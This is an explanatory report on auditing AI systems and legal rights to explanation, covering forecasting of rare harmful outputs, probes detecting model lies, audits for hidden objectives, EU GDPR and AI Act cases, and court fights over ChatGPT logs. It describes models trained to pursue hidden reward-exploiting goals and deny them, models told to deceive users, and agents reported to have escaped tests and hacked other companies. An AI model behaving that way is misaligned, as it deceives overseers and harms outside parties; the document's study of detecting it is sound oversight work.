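Tests matter even more where people attack the system on purpose, because attackers don't behave like a random sample of customers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a trick that seems not to work may succeed if somebody repeats it often enough. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, if a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, a person who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

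### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test sample of any practical size. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss this failure, but the model would fail about a hundred times over ten billion prompts in real use.

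*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes estimating such risks from the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to each test prompt, even if it never gives one during the test. On a suitable scale, the highest of these probabilities lie close to a straight line, which the examiner extends to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts. When the researchers used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

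These forecasts are impressive for so little data, but they can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, estimating the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Forecasts can be badly wrong when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in real use, as a small random sample often will. A low forecast therefore offers little reassurance, though a high one is a good reason to investigate.

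The method also works best when the examiner can see the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many companies don't show. An examiner who sees only the replies has to estimate each probability by sending the same prompt many times.

### What access can replace

Companies often refuse to let an examiner see a model's internal computations but might agree to more queries. Whether the extra queries make up for the missing access depends on what the examiner is trying to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this tradeoff in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by giving simulated auditors different amounts of access, data and computing capacity.

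Each auditor was a "probe", a small neural network that the researchers trained on cases with known answers. They gave it three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second was to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to classify whether a language model's reply was a lie.

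| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
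| What helped most | Data and computing capacity | Internal access | The first hidden layer the probe could see |

A neural network calculates its output in stages called layers, and the hidden layers are those between the input and the output. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or word probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of access, data and probe size 64 times.

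For fairness gaps, internal access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A bigger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was reasonably large. The small benefit of internal access makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information. An examiner comparing refund rates should ask for more cases.

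The result for manipulated answers was the opposite. The researchers measured success with the AUC, as in the sepsis studies. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a probe given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about that level regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries helped little.

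The access the probe needed also depended on how well the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the substitute answer came from an input on which the model was about equally confident. When the researchers instead used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the scores were suspiciously close to the borderline, and a probe that saw them caught nearly every case. The set-up assumes that the developer can tell which queries to falsify, which is hard if they come from ordinary accounts.

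For lies, the researchers used transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true. The system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and the probe's input excluded that instruction. The table shows the largest probe's average AUC across the four language models.

| Transcripts | Reply text only | With word probabilities | With one hidden layer | With all six hidden layers tested |
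|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first hidden layer, the one nearest the output, added an average of 0.13 to the AUC across all the settings, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A company that lets an examiner see that one layer therefore gives her nearly all the benefit of seeing hidden layers in this task. A probe 25 times larger improved the AUC by at most 0.035. Such access also takes little computing, since running all of the roughly 20,800 transcripts through the four models took 2.4 hours of processor time.

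Goyal and colleagues describe the trade between resources as an "exchange rate" and draw curves through the combinations that give equally good results. For the Mistral model, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave an AUC of 0.86, about the same as 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer (0.85), so an examiner could accept ten times as much data in place of the layer. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without the layer gave 0.88, while 100 with it gave 0.98, so no amount of data in the experiment made up for the missing access.

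These rates are a poor guide to what a contract should require. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from synthetic data, while a real lending model may use hundreds of inputs. The rates differed even among four language models doing the same task. A better probe might also succeed with less, so the results show what is enough for one kind of auditor, not what every auditor needs. The experiment also left out documents, logs and training data.

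The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With all the data and access available, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, the model lied on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects by choosing a different answer from its usual one. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on this test. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training transcripts slightly worsened average performance on new kinds of lies, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An examiner who reports a lie detector's accuracy should say which kinds of lies she tested it on.

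### Searching for a hidden objective

Counting works when the examiner knows what a failure looks like. If the vendor claims that a model has no hidden objective, the examiner first has to guess what to look for.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this problem into a game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

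This gives only moderate support to Casper and colleagues' argument that queries alone are not enough. The evidence comes from one model, and only one team lacked internal access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The training data may have been more useful, because people can search it for passages about the behaviour.

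*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), however, reports a larger experiment on 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that had a second model write many varied passages for the target model to continue.

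Tools for inspecting the model's internals did less well. On one easier group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, and on the hardest group they lowered it slightly. No tool of either kind helped much on the hardest models.

Black-box tools may therefore find more than the 2025 game suggested, if the examiner uses them well. But the best ones relied on functions that customers usually don't have in a chat window, such as making the model continue raw text or choosing the first words of its reply. An examiner should ask for these functions by name, since a company can provide them without revealing the weights. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and it often failed to use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of the text-continuation tool, the investigator never tried it. A better investigator might get more out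 of the internal tools too.

### When more evidence makes an audit worse

An examiner who gets access to everything still has to work out which items are relevant to the claim. As described earlier, some AI-written audit reports in Yoo's experiment cited evidence from the wrong case. The experiment also measured what happens as the amount of evidence grows.

One package of evidence held about three items on average, all taken from the policy passage itself. Another held about 20 items on the internal workings of a second model that had processed the passage. Reviewers judged the reports based on the larger package to be worse, although those reports cited about ten items each instead of four and looked better supported. On a five-point scale, the average score for tying claims to the text fell from 4.52 to 3.25 with the larger package, and the score for misusing evidence rose from 1.00 to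 2.50. The two sets of reports were about equally correct.

The report-writing model made almost as many citations to the package from the wrong case, 9.65 per report. It was especially likely to cite the short readable labels that a tool had attached to patterns inside the second model, citing 93% of them when they belonged to the right passage and 96% when they belonged to the wrong one. It evidently cited labels regardless of whether they were relevant.

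Internal evidence did help when the model also had the passage-based items. Reviewers rated those reports most useful on average, at 4.92 compared with 4.68 for the passage-based items alone, although misuse was still higher. Yoo did not test human auditors, who may be more careful. But auditors with thousands of logs to read will often use a language model to summarise them, and then they face the same risk.

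Yoo's use of the wrong evidence suggests an easy check for real audits. Before relying on a summary of 300 refund conversations, the examiner can slip ten conversations from another shop into the set to be summarized. If the summary cites them as readily as the rest, she should go back to the original records.

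## Explaining a decision to the person affected

A regulator could learn from three hundred conversations how often the retailer's agent goes wrong, but the woman with the coffee machine wants to know what happened in hers. She needs a reason she can understand, check and argue with. For some automated decisions, people in the European Union have a legal right to such an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading judgment on what the explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law.

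### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had used an automated assessment that rated her creditworthiness too low. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and had already told her enough.

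The credit agency had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating it. The score suggested that her credit was very good, yet she had just been refused a €10 contract. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that later referred the case to the CJEU, thought it highly probable that the agency's information was untrue. There may be a more innocent explanation, since credit agencies sometimes calculate one score for a business and another for the person who asks, but in that case the agency had explained the wrong score to her.

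In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency must either provide the information or properly justify withholding it. The agency provided nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused on the ground that the agency had done enough. She appealed to the Verwaltungsgericht, which then had to spell out what the agency must hand over. It appointed a professor as an expert, who listed the minimum:

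- the personal data that the agency had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the formula gave CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

From the last item, CK could see how close she had been to a better result. For her to verify all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores belonged to other people, which raised a second confidentiality problem.

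### What the CJEU decided

The GDPR right applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The phone operator, not the agency, had refused the contract. But in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already held that a score can itself be such a decision if a business relies heavily on it.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the assessment worked and of its result. The judges reasoned that people can't properly exercise their right to contest an automated decision and give their point of view unless they understand the reasons for it. They also compared translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "meaningful" information, the Dutch word is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Polish to "important", and the judges decided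 that the information should be all of these.

The agency therefore has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complicated the calculation was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the score the agency disclosed differed from the one behind the refusal, it must also explain the difference.

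A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person affected may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide the result in advance.

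### Two letters to CK

Both of the following letters are invented, and so are the scoring system and all the numbers. The first is inadequate:

> Your score is 92 out of 100, which indicates very good credit standing. We calculated it using a recognised statistical method from socio-demographic data, which we weighted equally. The method is a trade secret, so we cannot tell you more.

CK would not learn from this which data the agency used or why the operator refused her. If the agency sent a page of coefficients instead, it would have disclosed far more and she would probably be no wiser. This letter is adequate:

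> On 3 March the phone operator asked us how likely you were to pay your bills. We gave you 52 points out of 100, and the operator refuses anybody with fewer than 60. The attached table shows all the data about you that we used. You would have had 62 points, enough for the contract, if we had no unpaid bill on record for you or if you had lived at your address for at least two years. Being 25 instead of 24 would have added only three points. The score of 92 that we sent you earlier came from a general calculation that ignores unpaid bills, and the operator never received it. If the bill is not yours, or you have paid it, you can send us proof and we will correct the record and recalculate your score. You can also ask the operator to have a person review the refusal.

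| Data used | CK's data | Points | What would have changed the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Same for everybody | 50 | Nothing |
| Age | 24 | 3 | 6 points from age 25 |
| Time at address | 5 months | 0 | 4 points from six months, 10 from two years |
| Area | Average record of paying bills | 4 | 7 points in an area with a better record |
| Unpaid bills | One, for €80 | −5 | 5 points with none |
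| Total | | 52 | The operator required 60 |

CK can now dispute the €80 bill or object that the agency is judging her by her neighbours. Even if she does neither, she knows that waiting another month, until she has lived at the address for six months, would not be enough.

The letter covers most of the expert's list, since the formula is just a sum. It doesn't reveal how the agency decided what each fact was worth, which is probably the more valuable secret. A competitor who collected enough of these letters could still reconstruct the table. If that worries the agency, it could show the full table to the authority and ask permission to send CK only the text of the letter, including what would have changed the result.

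When the cause is simple, a much shorter explanation will do. The retailer could write to the woman with the coffee machine: "Our agent used returns terms that we had replaced on 1 November. Under the current terms you had until 31 January, so we have refunded you."

### Who checks that the explanation is true

The second letter could be a lie. CK can add up the points and check her own data, but she can't tell whether the operator's threshold was really 60, or whether the agency also used her sex and left it out of the table.

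The Vienna court had asked the CJEU whether the information must be full enough for her to verify that it matches the actual decision. The CJEU did not require this. It noted that she can obtain her personal data and check that they are correct, and it said the agency must describe the procedure it "actually applied", but it gave her no way to test that description. Someone with the necessary skills could have tested it using the expert's formula and list of other people's scores.

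The authority can check the explanation for CK. The GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs and binds its staff to professional secrecy. It could recalculate her score and compare it with other people's without showing her their data. But it may never check if the agency sends a plausible false letter and CK has no reason to complain. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the authority its calculation, so it may face closer scrutiny than one that makes up an answer. The authority could reduce the advantage of lying by recalculating a random sample of the decisions that companies have explained.

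In CK's case, the phone operator's records would be quicker to check. If the operator had received a score of 52 while the agency told CK it was 92, comparing them would expose the discrepancy without the formula. If the agency had also lodged a dated fingerprint of its points table before the refusal, it could not later substitute a new table written to match its letter.

These checks need staff. In a newsletter, the DSB, Austria's data protection authority, reported that budget pressure would prevent it from replacing most of its roughly 20 trainees from July 2025, even though it was taking on new work, including on AI. Delay is another weakness. More than five years passed between the federal court's ruling for CK and the CJEU's judgment. The Verwaltungsgericht can set a daily penalty for a company that doesn't comply, but only after someone has established what the company must do to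 comply.

### Models whose reasons are hard to state

A points table is easy to explain. Suppose the agency instead used a neural network with 300 inputs. The unpaid bill would no longer have a fixed value, because its effect might depend on CK's age, her address and many other inputs. Even the agency's engineers might not be able to explain why the network scored her as it did.

They could still find out what would have changed the result, by running the network again with altered data. If f is the model, x is CK's data and t is the pass mark, they look for data x′ such that

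f(x′) ≥ t

and x′ differs from x as little as possible. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It can be true even if nobody understands the network, and the agency can give it without disclosing any weights.

The agency can usually choose among many possible answers. It could leave out the unpaid bill, which CK might have disputed successfully, and tell her only to stay at her address for two years. It also has to decide what counts as a small change, since there is no natural way to compare a year of age with an €80 debt. Some facts can't change separately. If CK moved to an area with a better payment record, her time at her address would fall to zero. She should therefore be able to name the facts she wants tested, and the agency should test every fact that might be wrong.

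A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a single rerun proves little and the company has to repeat the test. If the model refused 18 times out of 20 with the bill on record and three times out of 20 without it (invented figures again), the bill clearly mattered, though it did not determine the outcome by itself. Asking the model for its reasons would be quicker, but its answer may be false, as Grok's explanations of its own behaviour suggested.

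An explanation that covers all 300 inputs can't be short. The agency could list all of CK's data in an annex and limit the letter to the few facts that could have changed the result. A company that can't work out which facts those are should probably use a simpler model for decisions like this one. The CJEU did not require this, but it held that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain.

### How later cases applied the ruling

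On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB, 2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services. The DSB warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that an explanation must deal with the individual's own case. Companies that claimed trade secrecy might have to give the information to the authority, and those that failed to explain could be fined.

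Later that year the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published a decision in which the authority applied the GDPR to two companies, neither of which had told a man whether it had made an automated decision about him, or by what logic. The authority also acted against the first company's automated scoring of his ability to pay, but it rejected his complaint that the second had broken the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. In what appears to be the same case, datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* identifies one of the companies as an energy supplier and reports that the authority accepted its need to automate decisions about contracts. So a company can be entitled to automate a decision and still break the law by not explaining it.

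Some companies deny that they have made any automated decision to explain. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that made this argument. The court rejected it because other businesses relied substantially on the agency's scores when deciding whether to offer contracts.

Austria's highest administrative court has since made this argument harder for individuals to win. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score, as such companies do before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments. Two years later he asked the credit agency for information about his data. A lower court held that the agency owed him an explanation because its score was a decisive factor in how businesses treated their customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling on 11 June 2026 because the lower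 court had not established that anybody had used the score to make a particular decision about him, or that such a decision had affected him significantly. It held that the mere possibility was not enough.

This is a reasonable reading of a right that concerns decisions, but it can defeat the right's purpose. CK knew about the refusal and the reason for it. But if a shopping website doesn't offer someone the option to pay by invoice, they may not know that a company has refused them anything, and only the company and the agency have the records that would show it.

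According to the German court LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), if a business pays for an agency's scores, a court will presume that the score significantly influenced its decision unless there is evidence to the contrary. This puts more of the burden on businesses, which is fairer because an individual can rarely prove what happened inside two companies. Even with this presumption, the Austrian man would still have had to show that there was a decision.

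*Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports another request for a CJEU ruling on automated credit scoring, so the court may have to return to the subject.

### Secret scores for teachers in Houston

In 2017, an American court considered whether people must be able to verify a secret score, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. A union challenged the way a Texas school district rated its teachers. The district relied partly on a score that compared pupils' test results with the progress a statistical model predicted, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its equations and source code secret, even from the district.

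The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not correct one teacher's score in isolation. It said a correction would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. The judge realised that this made the problem worse, because if each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not verify hers without the data behind everybody's. A letter like the one to CK, with a few points for each fact, would not have been enough for her.

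The judge concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct. He allowed the union to take its claim to trial under the constitutional right to due process, which prevents public bodies from depriving people of property, including some jobs, without a fair procedure. But he did not think SAS should have to reveal its trade secrets. If a public body's use of a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy was to overturn the policy. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

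The Houston ruling is stricter than the CJEU's in one respect. The Houston judge asked whether the teachers themselves could check their scores, whereas the CJEU considered it enough for CK to receive an explanation and for an authority to examine the trade secrets. But the American constitutional right binds only public bodies, so it would not have helped a customer whom a private phone company had refused.

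### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. If an AI system ranks a job applicant near the bottom and a recruiter rejects her after a real review, she may have no such right.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have made the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human was also involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act and applies only where EU law does not already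 provide such a right.

In a case like CK's, the phone operator would be the deployer and would owe the explanation. It might not know how the credit agency calculated the score, so it would be wise to require that information in its contract with the agency. In Austria, the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) has written a manual for the social ministry on how businesses should answer requests for an explanation.

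BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls on the EU to draft guidelines on how deployers should interpret Article 86, and bases its own reading on the CJEU's judgment. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. It also wants a short deadline for deployers to give reasons when they refuse a request. The deadline is sensible, but an explanation of a decision's main elements would rarely show whether a vendor had tested its data properly. A regulator is in a better position to find that out.

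Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), and the EU kept that date when it amended the Act in July. But the right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) postponed to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, though people probably can't use it until then.

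Many people will have to wait longer, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is that public authorities must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that keeps an old credit-scoring system largely unchanged may never have to explain a decision under Article 86. Its customers would have to rely on the GDPR and first show that the decision was solely automated.

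## Producing evidence for regulators and courts

A customer who gets no explanation from her bank can complain to a regulator or sue. A regulator can demand records that the bank would not send her, and a court can order the bank to give them to her lawyers. EU law makes regulators start with documents and ask for source code last. American courts have more freedom, and one rejected OpenAI's attempt to narrow a request for 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

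### What EU authorities can demand

Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which also oversee the safety of other products, check high-risk systems such as software that sorts CVs. The European Commission's AI Office checks general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

A national authority can ask the provider of a high-risk system for the documents that show the system complies with the Act, and for the automatic logs the provider controls. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as it needs them for its work. The provider may give this access remotely. The authority can get source code only if it sends a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has either exhausted the tests and checks it could make with the data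 and documents or found them insufficient.

An authority that suspects a CV-sorting tool of marking down women who have taken career breaks would read the vendor's report on bias testing, look at how the training data labelled people with career gaps, and run pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap through the tool. If the pairs get different scores and the documents don't explain why, the authority has a good argument for seeing the code, which might contain a rule that deducts points before the model processes the CV.

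Article 74 mentions source code but not weights. The Act's rules for notified bodies, which certify some high-risk systems before sale, do mention a trained model's parameters. A vendor could use this difference to resist a market surveillance authority that wanted to inspect a model's weights.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation it must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state its purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, without first finding the documents inadequate. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including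 source code. It can fine a provider solely for refusing access.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges the authorities and anyone who works for them to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it when it is no longer needed. After deletion, an authority can't re-examine the data if someone challenges its findings, so it would be wise to keep a cryptographic hash of each file it examined, which can be used to check whether a copy produced later is identical.

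| Article | What the authority can get | When it can use the power |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Documents and data on high-risk systems; source code as a last resort | For most uses, from 2 December 2027, when the requirements for high-risk systems start |
| 78 | Nothing; it sets the duty of confidence | Since 2 August 2025 |
| 91 | Documents and answers from providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |
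| 92 | Access to the general-purpose model for evaluation | Since 2 August 2026 |

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their own duties under the Act.

### Inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use its new powers for the first time in a serious dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the victims were Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

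Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped from tests. The exemption would be much harder to claim if a company was testing a model it already sold. The Commission therefore needs to know which version was running on which day.

In the United States, the FTC can investigate AI companies under ordinary consumer protection law. If it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which is an order to produce documents, answer questions or testify. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents,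 safeguards and privacy policies. Such documents would let the FTC check a company's public claims against its evidence, as it did with Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, even if no regulator has asked. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state doesn't have to release the reports under its public records law, so a developer can't object that reporting would expose its secrets to competitors.

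The law's definition of an incident is much narrower than its name. It covers four events:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
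- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This definition left out the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked another company's systems. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth event comes close to covering the break-in, and it depends on the developer first making a judgement about catastrophic risk. A definition based on what the system did, such as entering someone else's computers without permission, would have covered it. Such a definition would also be easier to apply in the first days after an incident, before anyone knows how much harm it caused.

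### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles without permission. A federal court in Manhattan is hearing the case with other copyright suits from newspapers and authors. The newspapers allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their work in its answers. OpenAI relies on fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. Only ChatGPT's logs can show how often it reproduces articles and what else people use it for.

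The newspapers asked in May 2024 for the logs related to their content. OpenAI (2025) explained in a brief to the court that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where it can search only a few details such as the date. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of the New York Times. The two sides agreed to work from a sample.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was deleting conversations, some at users' request. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users wanted to delete. Four months later, OpenAI still hadn't said it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise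 delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some probably do, but most people who delete a conversation about their health or marriage have other reasons. The order was easier to justify as a temporary measure, because the court could later allow preserved chats to be deleted but could not recover deleted ones. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

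The parties then argued about the size of the sample. The newspapers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations involved their work. The last column of the table applies that estimate to each proposal.

| Proposal | Conversations | Likely to involve the newspapers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, May 2025 | Over 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 20 million | 200 to 1,200 |
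| Newspapers, July 2025 | 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Only search results from the 20 million | Up to 200 to 1,200 |

The newspapers accepted 20 million conversations but kept the right to ask for more. In August they chose the conversations from a list of metadata, so OpenAI could not pick a sample that favored it. OpenAI then began to retrieve and unpack the conversations and de-identify them by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

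In October the two sides said they had understood their agreement differently. The newspapers expected the whole sample. OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the sample, and offered to hand over the conversations that matched. It would use search terms and "n-gram matching", which looks for strings of words that also appear in an article. For the rest, it would supply the results of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type, so the newspapers could study how people used ChatGPT without reading the conversations. The newspapers accused OpenAI of going back on its word.

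On 7 November, in a further order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang told OpenAI to produce all 20 million whether or not it had agreed to. In her view, OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the case's protective order were inadequate. A protective order limits who may see evidence and how they may use it. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of five million records.

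Wang gave fuller reasons on 3 December, when she refused to reconsider. She found that conversations containing the newspapers' text were relevant to whether OpenAI had infringed their copyright. Millions of conversations without that text were also relevant, because OpenAI argued in its defence that people mostly used ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the newspapers' articles.

Reports differ on what share of the logs this was. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) gives 0.5%, which would mean that OpenAI had four billion logs in total. Wang put the share at less than 0.05% and the total at tens of billions, which are consistent with each other.

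### OpenAI's privacy objection

OpenAI asked Stein to overturn Wang's orders, arguing mainly that the conversations belonged to people who had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. The newspapers themselves estimated that at least 99.994% of the conversations did not involve their work.

OpenAI also argued that the chats could still do harm after de-identification. Its tool removed names and numbers but left information that was private without identifying anyone, such as source code, trading strategies, medical details and finances. Two witnesses had said so under oath, and nobody had contradicted them. People can also be identified after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

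The newspapers wanted ChatGPT users' conversations, but the Times had resisted handing over its own staff's conversations with a tool built on OpenAI's models. It cited reporters' privilege, and Wang had refused to order their disclosure. OpenAI asked why private details deserved protection in the Times's logs but not in those of people outside the case. The objection was reasonable, although journalists' sources have special legal protection that most private conversations lack.

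OpenAI relied mainly on a 2010 appeals court ruling about wiretaps in an insider-trading case. The court held that the judge should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations, and that a protective order was not enough because it did not stop the opposing side from hearing the calls. OpenAI also cited a case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge made the plaintiffs use search terms to avoid exposing users' anxieties about food. It argued that the Californian order was different because Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the judge did not have to consider whether to order its disclosure.

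Finally, OpenAI complained that Wang had ignored its less intrusive proposal. Federal rules require judges to limit requests for evidence if a party can get the evidence from a more convenient or less burdensome source.

Stein affirmed both orders on 5 January 2026. He had to decide only whether Wang's rulings were clearly wrong or contrary to law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. Like Wang, he relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and the protective order. He also said the logs differed from the wiretaps. The callers had not known they were being recorded, and the recordings might have been illegal, whereas users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as quoted in Pearl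 Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026).

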